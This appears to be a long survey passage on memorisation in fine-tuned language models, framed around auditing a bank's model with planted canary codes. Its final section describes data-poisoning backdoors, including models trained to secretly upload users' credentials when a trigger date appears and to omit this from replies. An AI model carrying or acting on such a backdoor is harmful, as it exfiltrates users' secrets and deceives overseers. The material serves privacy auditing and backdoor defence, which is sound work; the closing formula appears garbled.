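In the bank experiment, median exposure rose with dose when redacted codes were spread evenly through training at a constant learning rate. It was 0.98 without canaries, 3.95 at a dose of 4, 8.90 at 8 and 13.29 at 16. The rise can be sudden. On the financial questions, Qwen3-14B's median exposure was 2.46 at a dose of 16 and reached the maximum at 32. The image models reached their maximum at doses between 4 and 16.

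Codes often rank first before the model outputs them. At a dose of 16, 199 of 216 codes ranked first for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but greedy decoding produced only 73. At doses of 1 and 2, none of the four image models produced any code, although a few codes ranked first.

Raising the dose also removes ordinary data. Sixty-four canaries at a dose of 64 take up 4,096 of the bank's 10,003 examples, so a comparison of two doses also compares two different training mixtures. Very high doses are mainly useful for ensuring that the model recalls the canaries. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) trained a model on 20 text canaries for 40 epochs, until it recalled all of them, then fine-tuned it on data without canaries. This design can't show how few appearances would have been enough for recall.

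### Placement

Schwarzschild and colleagues then kept the dose at eight and put all eight appearances in the first, middle or last fifth of training. They compared a constant learning rate with cosine decay, a common schedule in which the rate falls from its peak along a smooth curve. The median exposures were:

| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
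| Cosine decay | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

At a constant learning rate, later canaries leave a stronger trace, possibly because less training follows them and the model has less chance to forget them. Under cosine decay, however, the last updates are very small. If the rate falls to zero, it averages about 3% of its peak over the last fifth of training. The peak in this experiment was twice the constant rate, so early canaries got updates almost twice as large as under the constant schedule, and late ones about one-fifteenth as large.

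The bank experiment can't show that the shape of the schedule caused the reversal, because the schedules also differed in peak and total learning rate. The screenshot experiments are better evidence, because their two schedules had the same peak and the reversal appeared in all four models with every random seed. The researchers also tested each group of canaries 16 to 23 updates after its last appearance. With a constant learning rate, exposure still rose from early to late canaries, so forgetting can't fully explain that rise.

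The gap between appearances can also matter. Under cosine decay, Qwen2.5-VL-7B memorised canaries better when their two appearances were 125 updates apart than when they were 16 apart, possibly because the wider gap put the first appearance at a higher learning rate. Reporting only that each canary appeared eight times leaves out information that could change the result from near chance to the maximum.

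### Other canaries in the data

*The Secret Sharer* suggests inserting some canaries once and others tens, hundreds or thousands of times. If they all go into the same run, the frequent canaries can affect the results for the rare ones. In the bank experiment, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every other canary also appeared four times. Their median exposure rose to 13.29 when other canaries in the same run appeared 16, 32 or 64 times. An auditor with only the second result would conclude that four appearances are enough for full memorisation.

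This comparison changes two things at once, since the mixed runs contained 1,856 canary examples and the others only 256. Another experiment avoids this problem by using the same examples in both versions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on emails with 64 canaries that each appeared eight times, the last time about 95% of the way through training. They added a second group of 64 canaries, which also appeared eight times each, with the last appearances at either 90% or 99%. When the second group ended at 90% rather than 99%, exposure was higher for 86% of the measurements in the first group, and the median increase was 4.77 bits.

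The cause is unclear. The earlier group might teach the model the format of a canary, so that it only has to learn the code from later ones. To test this, the researchers replaced the repeated canaries with 512 different ones that appeared once each. The median exposure for the first group was 1.16, compared with 7.21 after the repeated canaries and 1.91 with no second group. Seeing the format 512 times apparently wasn't enough, although this test used only one seed. Adding frequent canaries doesn't always raise exposure either. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it slightly lowered the median for canaries that appeared once, from 2.43 to 2.03.

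The Google researchers recommend planting canaries in the run that produces the final model, which saves a training run and tests the model that customers will use. But if planted codes make a model better at memorising other planted codes, they might also make it better at memorising real customers' numbers. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test this. Until somebody does, it seems safer to plant canaries in a copy of the run and keep them out of the model that the bank deploys.

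### A plan for the bank

The following plan applies these results to the bank's model. It assumes that the auditor can train extra copies, which is practical when a run takes only 313 updates.

1. **Describe the real records.** The auditor counts how often reference numbers appear in the input, the target or both, and how often a record repeats. She also notes the learning-rate schedule and the order of the data.
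2. **Make the canaries.** She writes 192 customer records, gives them random codes, and assigns them at random to three groups of 64: test canaries, extra canaries for one comparison, and controls that no model trains on. She fixes the prompts and the decoding settings before training.
3. **Train the copies.** She trains each arrangement in the table below with three random seeds, which makes 27 runs. Canaries replace ordinary examples, and their codes are redacted in the input and spread through training unless the table specifies otherwise.
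4. **Test every record.** She measures exposure with the code hidden, computes the chance of extraction at the settings the bank will deploy, and checks what the model writes when the code is hidden, shown and replaced. She also measures accuracy on held-out queries.

| Arrangement | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No canaries | Baseline exposure and accuracy |
| All test canaries at a dose of 1, 4, 16 or 64, in separate runs | Effect of repetition |
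| Dose of 64, with the code visible in the input | Copying against recall |
| Dose of 4, half the canaries early and half late, then a second run with the halves exchanged | Effect of placement |
| Dose of 4, plus the extra canaries at a dose of 16 | Effect of other canaries |

Each experiment needs at least three seeds. In the three repetitions of the bank experiment, the median exposure at a dose of four was 2.86, 4.89 and 3.60 bits, so a difference of one or two bits between single runs could be chance. Having 64 canaries in each run doesn't solve this problem, because all 64 are measured on the same model.

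The auditor should report the median and spread of the canaries' exposures for each run. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) planted 10 canaries 20 times each and reported the highest exposure. Even if a model has learned nothing about the canaries, the highest of 10 exposures will be above 3.9 half the time, and a reader who compares that with the usual baseline of 1 could mistake it for memorisation.

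What she can conclude depends on the pattern of results:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Codes planted 64 times rank no higher than the controls | No conclusion. The canaries may not have reached the training data, or the scoring may be faulty. |
| Codes planted 64 times rank high, but those planted once or four times match the controls in every arrangement | Training left no detectable trace of such codes at the lower doses. |
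| Hidden codes rank above the controls, but the model doesn't output them | The model has retained information about them. Somebody who can see its probabilities could guess the codes faster. |
| The model outputs hidden codes more often than control codes | The model recalls them, and a comparable customer record could leak in the same way. |
| The model outputs a code only when the input shows it, and follows replacements | The model is copying. This is no evidence of memorisation. |
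| The results change with placement or the extra canaries | The auditor should report the range and not name a safe number of appearances. |

A test that finds no leaked codes also has limited precision. If the model outputs none of 64 hidden codes, the true leak rate for such codes could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. For a bank with 10,000 such records, this would be about 460 customers. More canaries would reduce the uncertainty, but they would also replace more of the ordinary data and might affect one another.

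An outside auditor usually can't carry out this plan. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an alternative for services that may train on their users' documents. The auditor opens ordinary accounts, uploads realistic documents that contain a marker, and asks questions that lead the service to retrieve those documents. She controls the documents and the questions, but would not normally know how often or when they appear in training. Given the OpenAI results, failing to detect her canaries would be weak evidence that the service didn't train on them.

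### From canaries to customers' records

Schwarzschild and colleagues make no claim about how often models memorise real private data. They consider random codes a reasonable stand-in for something like a social security number, but a poorer one for facts about a person's life. They tested a limited set of prompts with greedy decoding, so other prompts might extract codes that theirs did not.

Natural language may be harder to memorise than codes. For *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models*, Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022) wrote 50 sensitive but ordinary-sounding sentences and planted them in Reddit posts. In pilot tests, their models showed no sign of memorising sentences that appeared eight times or fewer, whereas codes in the bank experiment had a median exposure of 8.90 at a dose of eight. However, their largest model had 82 million weights, and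 their main test was whether it could produce the last two words of a sentence. The smaller model and less sensitive test could also explain the difference.

The Google experiments allow a fairer comparison, because the planted texts included real emails from Enron. At the same number of repetitions, the real emails were harder to detect and reconstruct than the best artificial texts. An audit with well-chosen canaries may therefore overstate the risk for a typical customer. Some customers could still face a higher risk than the audit measures, because their records may be more unusual than any canary.

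The bank may be able to avoid part of this problem by testing real numbers directly. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) uses random strings that already occur in training data, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web addresses. The auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format and use them as controls, without planting anything or retraining the model. If the bank assigned its reference numbers at random, it could likewise rank a real customer's number against numbers it never issued. The test would then cover real records with the dose, placement and context they had in training.

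## Memorising a few examples while test scores stay good

Developers usually approve a fine-tuned model based on its held-out performance. In the OpenAI bank experiment, held-out performance improved by about as much whether or not the model had memorised any codes. Studies by other researchers since 2021, with different models and kinds of text, also found that a pretrained model can memorise training examples after very few exposures, often while its held-out scores stay level or improve. The exceptions help to explain when memorisation damages a model and when it does not affect the scores.

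### Wrong labels in BERT

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that developers mostly fine-tune to label text rather than write it. They fine-tuned it to mark the names of people, organisations and places in news reports. To detect memorisation, they gave some of the training words random wrong labels. No general rule leads to a random label, so a model that reproduces one must have memorised it. They scored the model by F1, which combines the share of its marked names that are correct with the share of real names it finds.

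BERT's training went through three phases. During fitting, the scores on the training data and held-out validation data both rose quickly. During settling, both levelled off for several epochs. By then BERT had learned the general patterns and gave most of the mislabelled words their correct labels, so it matched the wrong labels less often than random guessing would have. During memorisation, the training score climbed again as BERT fitted the wrong labels, and the validation score fell.

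If a developer stops training in the settling phase, the wrong labels do little harm. With 30% of the labels wrong, the validation score in that phase was only 0.9% lower. The settling phase seems to depend on pretraining, because a BERT model that started from random weights didn't have one. Two later pretrained models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, went through the same phases as BERT.

The settling phase also makes the wrong labels easy to find. After four epochs, Tänzer and colleagues computed the loss on each training example and looked for the threshold that best divided the losses into a low group and a high group. The high group consisted almost entirely of mislabelled examples. This detector's F1 score was 94.0% when 10% of the labels were wrong and 97.9% when half were. The method has to be used before the model memorises the wrong labels, because the loss on those examples then falls and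 no longer distinguishes them from the rest.

### Fitting examples without generalising from them

BERT did much worse when a whole category was rare. The researchers kept only 5 to 95 of the sentences that contained a place name. BERT needed about 25 examples before it marked any place names in new text, and its score levelled off at around 100 examples. On a collection of biomedical texts, the minimum was almost 50.

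BERT's score on the training sentences stayed about the same however few examples there were. It also learned the rare examples sooner when there were fewer of them, often in the earliest epochs. BERT had fitted these examples but could not apply what it learned from them to other sentences.

The two results are compatible because memorising an example is in one respect easier than labelling a new one. A model can label a training sentence correctly using anything that distinguishes it from the other sentences, such as an unusual word nearby, but to label a new sentence correctly it has to use something that place names have in common. Many rules fit five sentences, and most of them fail on a sixth. The thousands of training sentences without a place name may also make the model worse at recognising the rare category, because it learns from them that the label is improbable.

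The few examples contained useful information that standard fine-tuning failed to extract. Tänzer and colleagues built a variant of BERT that averages its internal representations of the examples in each category and assigns a new word to the category with the nearest average. With 15 sentences containing place names, this variant scored 40 points higher than ordinary BERT. Similarly, the email models in the OpenAI experiments memorised their training codes without learning to convert new ones.

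An auditor therefore can't conclude from poor generalisation that the model hasn't memorised its training examples. Suppose the bank adds five customers' messages about a new type of card to the training data, and the fine-tuned model still sorts new messages about this card into the wrong topic. The model may nevertheless have memorised all five.

### Errors that people make

Random errors turn out to be unusually easy for a model to ignore. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NOISEBENCH*, used part of the same news collection and compared random errors with real ones. They had a corrected version of the labels, plus six versions containing mistakes by expert annotators, crowdworkers, automatic labelling methods and the language model GPT-3.5. For each they made an artificial counterpart, with random errors that confused the same categories about as often. They then fine-tuned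 a larger relative of BERT on every version and tested it on corrected labels:

| Training labels | Share of errors | Test score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 0% | 94.0 |
| Expert annotators' mistakes | 5.5% | 89.8 |
| Random errors imitating the experts | 5.9% | 93.7 |

The experts' mistakes lowered the score by over four points, while a similar number of random errors barely changed it. When the researchers extended training to 100 epochs, the model began to fit the experts' mistakes from the start, but fitted the random errors only after the delay that Tänzer and colleagues had found. By the end, it had fitted both kinds almost perfectly.

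Merdjanovska and colleagues suggest that real mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn. For example, an annotator may mark "Swiss" as a place every time it occurs. A model that learns this pattern will repeat the mistake in new sentences, which is why the test score falls. This is closer to learning a wrong rule than to memorising a particular sentence, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence that models can memorise without performing worse. But it means an auditor shouldn't rely on a settling phase to protect a model from bad data.

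The fall in the score was visible only because the test labels had been corrected. If the same annotators had labelled the test sentences, the model would have scored points for repeating their habitual mistakes. The bank could have this problem if the same employees label its training messages and its held-out ones. Researchers estimate that 5 to 7% of the original labels in this news collection are wrong, so even the runs to which Tänzer and colleagues added no errors contained some wrong labels.

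### Recognition after one exposure, recall after three

BERT took several epochs to memorise wrong labels, but models that generate text can retain whole sentences much sooner. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) trained each of 19 pretrained models, with between 125 million and 13 billion weights, on 600 sentences from recent blog posts that could not have been in their pretraining data. Each sentence appeared once, twice or three times.

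In the recognition tests, he compared the model's loss on a training sentence with its loss on a foil. After one exposure, almost all the models had a lower loss on the training sentence in nearly every case, even when the foil was very similar. In one pair, the foil differed only in using "duty" instead of "obligation". A model that had retained only the gist of the sentence could not have told the two apart.

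Recall took more exposures. Orhan gave each model the first half of each sentence, generated the rest by greedy decoding, and measured the overlap with the original. After one exposure, no model came close to perfect recall. After two, the best models, mostly the larger ones, did very well on ordinary sentences. After three, most models were nearly perfect, and the best could also reproduce many sequences of random words and strings of scrambled letters.

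Orhan found that one exposure lowered the loss of a model with 7 billion weights on the training sentences but left its loss on unseen sentences unchanged. A developer who monitored only the unseen sentences would have concluded that nothing had happened. When the training data instead consisted entirely of random words, the model's loss on those sequences fell below its loss on ordinary unseen sentences, which rose. A held-out test would have detected this change, but such training data are very different from a large, normal dataset with a few odd records.

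These results show how little exposure can be enough, but they don't show how much is typically needed. After about 20,000 runs, Orhan chose the learning rate and batch size that maximised memorisation in each experiment, although he reports that a wide range of learning rates gave similar results with a suitable batch size. The training set contained only the 600 sentences, so no ordinary examples could interfere with memorising them. Unlike most current models, the models he tested had not learned to follow instructions. Orhan also tested how long the memorised sentences last under further training.

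### Steps in the training loss

In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (2023), Howard and Whitaker describe what looked like the same effect in an ordinary fine-tuning run. They were fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice science questions for a public competition and expected the training loss to decline smoothly. Instead, it dropped abruptly at the end of each epoch, from about 0.8 to 0.5 after the first and from 0.5 to below 0.2 after the second. It hardly fell within the second and third epochs.

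The loss falls suddenly at the boundaries between epochs, which suggests that the model could recognise each question after training on it once. During the first epoch every batch is new to the model, so the loss measures how well it does on unseen questions. By the start of the second epoch, it has trained on every question once. If the model had been getting better at science questions in general, the loss would have fallen gradually within each epoch.

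Howard and Whitaker first suspected a fault in their training software, because they had always traced similar curves to a bug before. However, another developer got the same curve from code he had written himself. They also wondered whether LoRA was responsible, but other developers said they had seen the steps with full fine-tuning. These reports were all informal and could not rule out every fault.

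In a further experiment, which provides stronger evidence, the two developers trained for two epochs with the questions in the same order. In each epoch they raised the learning rate over the first 10% of the batches and then let it decay. If the model memorised questions in proportion to the learning rate, the second epoch should show a small improvement on the earliest questions, a large one on those that followed, and a smaller one on the last. The training loss matched this prediction. It fell sharply at about the point where the learning rate had peaked in the first epoch, and rose again towards the end. A software fault would have to depend on the learning rate in the same way to produce this curve. The result also fits OpenAI's later finding that canaries leave little trace when they appear at the end of a decaying learning-rate schedule.

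Their explanation for this is more speculative. They suggest that pretraining leaves a model in a state where small changes to the weights lead directly to a good solution, which makes large, effective steps possible. They tested memorisation through average losses in a few runs and didn't measure which questions the model retained.

As the model memorised the questions, its validation loss rose. In another run, over three epochs, the validation loss rose in the last epoch while accuracy on the same held-out questions kept improving. Loss and accuracy can rise together because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 0.7 in those cases and 0.1 in the others. Its average loss is 0.94. After more training, it answers 75 correctly with a probability of 0.95, but gives the right answer a probability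 of 0.01 in the remaining 25. Its average loss rises to 1.19.

Validation loss can rise as a side effect of memorisation even while accuracy improves, so an auditor has reason to ask for both the loss and accuracy curves. But a flat validation loss does not rule out memorisation, as Orhan's results show.

### Phone numbers that appeared once in the data

Orhan's sentences and the science questions contained no private information. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction from Large Language Models*, looked at phone numbers in emails from Enron. They fine-tuned two small open models with LoRA on a collection of 14,500 general emails and 2,000 target emails containing a phone number. Half of the target emails appeared once in the dataset, and the rest between two and five times. The researchers then gave each model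 the text that came before the number and used greedy decoding to complete it. They counted only exact matches:

| Copies in the dataset | Emails tested | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| 2 | 250 | 37.6% | 60.8% |
| 3 | 250 | 68.0% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 250 | 65.2% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 250 | 73.6% | 94.4% |

The small dip for Llama between three and four copies could be chance, because the margin of error with 250 emails is about six percentage points.

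These rates are far higher than in the OpenAI screenshot experiments, where no model produced any code after one or two appearances. Several differences could explain the gap. The table counts copies in the dataset, so a model trained for more than one epoch would have seen each copy more than once. Real phone numbers are also easier to predict than random codes. The same employee's number may occur in many emails, and the Enron emails have been public for years, so a pretrained model may already have memorised some of the numbers. The emails that appeared once also shared a training run with others that appeared up to five times, and in the bank experiment this kind of mixing was enough to raise the exposure of rare canaries. An auditor would need the usual controls before treating 33.5% as the effect of a single training example.

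Even so, the bank would be unwise to assume that a number is safe because it occurs only once in the data. Someone who extracted these numbers could also tell fairly well which were correct. When Al Sahili and colleagues compared a randomly chosen correct number with a randomly chosen incorrect one, the model had assigned the correct one the higher probability about 91% of the time. The person could make this comparison using only the probabilities, without the training data.

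### How a model can store wrong answers and still give right ones

A model can learn false answers without becoming worse at the task. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reason to Rote* by training a small model from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, with 5% of the sums replaced by wrong ones. Every digit of a wrong sum differed from the true digit, so correct arithmetic could not produce any part of it. By the end of training, the model almost always gave the wrong sums for the falsified problems and the right sums for the other training problems and 10,000 new ones.

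The model learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers. After about 4,000 updates, it gave the right answers to nearly all the falsified problems, even though it had trained only on wrong answers to them. It began to switch to the wrong answers after about 5,000 updates. This resembles the settling phase in BERT, although Du and colleagues point out that the order can vary, and that some models start to generalise only long after they have memorised their training data.

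The researchers then examined how the finished model, which has four layers, produces a memorised answer. They applied the model's final output step to the results of earlier layers to see which digit it would predict if it stopped there. On the falsified problems, the prediction after the third layer was the true first digit about half the time and the memorised one only about a tenth of the time. After the last layer, it was almost always the memorised digit. The model apparently still worked out the correct sum, then replaced it with the memorised answer.

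One falsified problem gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. The researchers identified the unit in the network that mattered most for this answer. Before memorisation, it was strongly active for a range of sums that included those from 7,000 to 9,000. Afterwards its general pattern had changed little, but its activity on this one problem had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the earlier activity in the later layers, the model mostly lost its memorised answers but could still add.

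A second experiment used questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" To answer a new question of this kind, a model must first work out who the mentor is. It could memorise a wrong answer to the whole question without this step, but memorisation still used the general method. When the researchers removed information about the mentor from the model's intermediate results, the model got worse at giving the memorised answers, though less so than at answering new questions correctly.

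This plausibly explains why held-out scores can fail to reveal memorisation. The model stores an exception that applies to one input and affects few others, and a held-out test doesn't contain that input. However, the evidence comes from tiny models with no pretraining, and at most 10% of their training answers were wrong. With a high enough share of errors, their general performance would collapse. A large fine-tuned model may not store a customer's reference number by the same mechanism.

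### Memorisation before the best checkpoint

Developers who train a model for several epochs usually save a copy, called a checkpoint, after each epoch and keep the one with the best validation result. This would limit memorisation if models memorised mainly after their performance peaked. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, tested when memorisation happens in eight open models with 1.4 to 70 billion weights. They fine-tuned each for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples from collections that included questions, news articles and instructions. After every epoch, they gave the model 12 to 20 tokens of a training text and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 20 exactly.

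Word-for-word memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before the model reached its best task score or lowest validation perplexity. Developers usually keep the checkpoint with the best validation result. In these cases, that checkpoint will already have memorised some of its training data, and the developer will have no reason to think she has trained for too long.

Her choice of validation measure affects how much the model memorises. Checkpoints with the best task score had memorised less than those with the best perplexity, and the gap was particularly large when the training data included instructions. Slack and Al Moubayed think the task score may depend more on abilities the model already has from pretraining, and so peaks sooner. If the bank only needs its model to name the right topic, it may gain little from further epochs that improve perplexity.

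Larger models memorised more. Without any countermeasures, the share of training texts that a model could complete averaged 12.2% for a model with 2.8 billion weights, 21.8% for one with 12 billion from the same family, and 25.7% for the 70-billion model. These percentages include any texts that the pretrained model could already complete, and some of the datasets are old and widely available. The rise from epoch to epoch is better evidence of memorisation in fine-tuning than the final level, because every checkpoint comes from the same pretrained model.

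### Differences between tasks

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned T5-base separately for five tasks. They gave each version the beginning of a training input and used plagiarism-detection software to check whether the output resembled the rest of any training input. Unlike most tests of recall, this one counts paraphrases and condensed versions as well as exact copies.

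| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 13.98% | 22.33% |
| Medical dialogue | 1.60% | 8.27% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 0.78% | 0.80% |
| Reading comprehension | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| Translation | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The increase is more meaningful than the final rate because the model already scored almost 14% on the news articles before any fine-tuning. Paraphrases account for most of the increase in both summarisation and dialogue, and exact copying in dialogue did not increase, so a search for identical strings would have missed nearly everything this experiment found.

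The datasets differ from task to task, which could explain the results. Zeng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of T5-base on the same reviews of rented clothes, one to summarise them and the other to classify them as positive or negative. The summarising model again memorised more. In tests with models of up to 3 billion weights, memorisation increased with size for summarisation and dialogue but not noticeably for the other tasks. The researchers propose that a model memorises more when its task requires it to track many details of the input. A summary can depend on any sentence in an article, whereas a few words are often enough to judge a review.

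A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that a model that has learned to answer "positive" or "negative" writes very little, so the software has little to compare with the training data. The model could still have retained information about the reviews that a test based on loss would detect. The experiment also searched only for text from the inputs. In the OpenAI bank experiment, the main task was to classify messages, which looks low-risk in this table, but the model memorised redacted codes that it had to write in its responses. The bank should pay more attention to what its target responses contain than to whether it calls the task classification.

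Slack and Al Moubayed also found differences between tasks, though much smaller ones than Zeng and colleagues found. In all the models for which they give a breakdown, memorisation was highest for following instructions, lower for summarisation and lowest for answering questions. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 29.7%, 26.5% and 20.8%. By subject, medical phrases, questions and names were the most likely to be memorised, and phrases from finance, news and reviews the least. It isn't clear how general this ranking is. The researchers attribute the low rate for news phrases to varied prose, but the high partial memorisation in the summarisation data, which also come from news, to stock phrases.

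### Predicting which examples a model will memorise

The bank would benefit from knowing before training which records are at risk. Orhan compared the sentences that a model recalled perfectly after one exposure with the rest. The recalled sentences were shorter, as expected, since the model had fewer words to get right. But before training, the model had assigned both groups the same probability on average, so a higher initial probability doesn't explain why some sentences were easier to memorise.

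This is compatible with the evidence that improbable secrets make the most sensitive canaries, because those canaries work best in tests based on loss, and Orhan tested recall. For the model to write a token, the token's probability must rise above that of every alternative, and it must rise more if the token was unlikely to begin with. An estimate of risk based on a record's initial probability could therefore be useful for one kind of test and useless for another. Orhan's sentences were also all ordinary prose from four blogs, so his comparison provides little evidence about truly unusual records.

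Warnings are easier to get once training has begun. Slack and Al Moubayed measured how many sequences of four to six tokens in the model's output matched the true continuation of a training text. Texts that the model could complete word for word after a given epoch usually had an elevated score one epoch earlier, and they also use this score to decide when to stop training early. The difference in scores was larger in bigger models. This method can't help with a run of only one epoch, such as the OpenAI bank experiment, unless the developer saves checkpoints within the epoch.

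A developer can mainly assess in advance the risk for groups of records. Repetition and a large model both raise that risk. A response that contains information missing from the input, like the redacted codes in the OpenAI experiments, is a particularly clear warning. The developer still can't use these signs to tell which of a thousand customers with similar records will have a number the model can recite.

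### Is memorisation a form of overfitting?

Whether memorisation is a symptom of training for too long, as many developers believe, depends partly on what they mean by overfitting. If overfitting means only that a model does better on its training data than on new data, memorising an individual example is overfitting by definition. Du and colleagues use the word this way, and call the memorisation of wrong labels a form of overfitting that is often harmless. Developers more often mean that a model's performance on new data has begun to suffer. In that case, memorisation should become a problem only after held-out scores have peaked, and a developer could avoid it by stopping training in time.

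The experiments with random wrong labels partly support this view, since BERT memorised those labels late and its validation score fell as it did so. But most of the other evidence contradicts it. Orhan's models recognised training sentences after a single exposure, and their loss on unseen sentences did not change. The models of Slack and Al Moubayed were often still improving on held-out data when they began to reproduce their training texts. Du and colleagues' model could still add after memorising 2,000 false sums.

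The harm from memorisation seems to depend on whether the memorised information affects the model's answers to new inputs. The experts' mistakes followed patterns that the model then applied to new sentences. A customer's reference number is irrelevant to sorting other customers' messages, so a model can memorise it without losing accuracy.

In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that good performance can even require memorisation, an argument that Du and colleagues cite. It applies to data with a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that each occur only once or twice. Suppose the bank's data include 100 unusual messages whose labels fit no general pattern. Sixty are about rare but real problems, 40 are mislabelled, and nothing in the data shows which are which. A model that ignores all 100 will fail the next customer who has one of the 60 rare problems. A model that memorises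 all 100 can help those customers, and its 40 false labels will do harm only if somebody sends a similar message. With enough rare cases, a model can get the best achievable score on new messages only by memorising individual examples, including some that are wrong.

This argument only works if the model can connect a new message with the one old message that resembles it. BERT could not do this for place names until it had about 25 examples, so some of what a model memorises about rare cases may bring no benefit. The argument is also no reason for the bank to want its model to retain reference numbers, which help with no future customer. If the argument holds, though, a training method that is good at learning from rare cases may also be good at retaining private details, and the bank may not be able to remove the second ability without weakening the first.

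The standard check for overfitting, which compares average training loss with average held-out loss, is also too coarse for an audit. Suppose 64 of the bank's 10,000 training records contain a four-digit number, and the model memorises all 64 numbers. If the loss on each number falls from 9.2 to 0.4, the average training loss per record falls by less than 0.06, and the held-out loss need not change. A developer would hardly notice such a small gap.

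## When a few examples become a triggered behaviour

A backdoor has to work on new messages, so retaining the planted records is not enough. Suppose somebody adds 50 records to the bank's data in which the message contains a certain phrase and the reply discloses account details. The fine-tuned model might only memorise those 50 replies, it might become more willing to disclose details to everybody, or it might learn the backdoor and disclose details when a new message contains the phrase.

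If the auditor only replays the planted records, she may see the same disclosures in all three cases. She needs new prompts to find out which has happened.

### Testing with the trigger, a near miss and no trigger

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions tested models on three kinds of new prompt. They measured the attack success rate on prompts containing the trigger. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar but different string on which the model behaves normally, and clean accuracy is the same share for prompts with neither string.

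The bank's auditor could take 200 new messages and send each in three versions. These made-up disclosure rates show how she might read the results:

| With the phrase | With a similar phrase | With neither | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1% | No sign of a backdoor, though the model may have memorised the planted records |
| 92% | 90% | 89% | A general change in behaviour |
| 91% | 64% | 1% | A backdoor with a loosely learned trigger |
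| 91% | 2% | 1% | A backdoor with a precisely learned trigger |

In the third row, near-trigger accuracy is only 36%, so customers could set off the backdoor by accident, and an auditor who knows the phrase only roughly has a fair chance of finding it. She would need the exact phrase to find the backdoor in the fourth row.

The new prompts also have to be different enough from the planted ones. Souly's team removed training questions that resembled their test questions, because a model could pass a test made of close paraphrases by relying on memorised examples. The choice of test inputs mattered a lot in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), where the researchers fine-tuned a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. Afterwards the patch made the network read almost any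 new image of a 0 to 4 as a 7, but only 9.8% of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. An auditor should therefore test both messages like the planted ones and messages about unrelated subjects.

If the model can use tools, she also has to record its actions. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that carry out software tasks by running commands. When the date in the system message was 2026, the models ran the command the user needed and a second one that uploaded the user's credentials. One model with 4 billion weights did this on 99.6% of new requests with the trigger date and 0.3% of the same requests with an earlier date. Its replies never mentioned the upload, because the replies in the training data hadn't. A comparison model trained only on the clean conversations never ran the upload command, so the poisoned conversations caused the uploads.

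### 250 documents in pretraining

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

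They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset to create a backdoor meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Training every combination with three random seeds produced 72 models.

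The researchers measured it by comparing the perplexity of text each model generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when a text's tokens are hard to predict, as in gibberish. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

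The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The attack had a similar effect on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times larger for the smaller one.

The researchers checked this result with a less crude behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of poisoned examples, the runs had similar attack success rates, even though some had trained on many more clean examples. But the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. Souly's team suggest that the model may need a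 certain number of consecutive updates that include poisoned data, and packing the same examples into fewer batches gives it fewer such updates.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already refuses harmful requests. Their data contained harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which were harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. There were always as many refusals as poisoned examples. Each run lasted one epoch with a constant learning rate, and they repeated each setting five times. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

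They summarised the results in a fitted formula:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\,p}}$$

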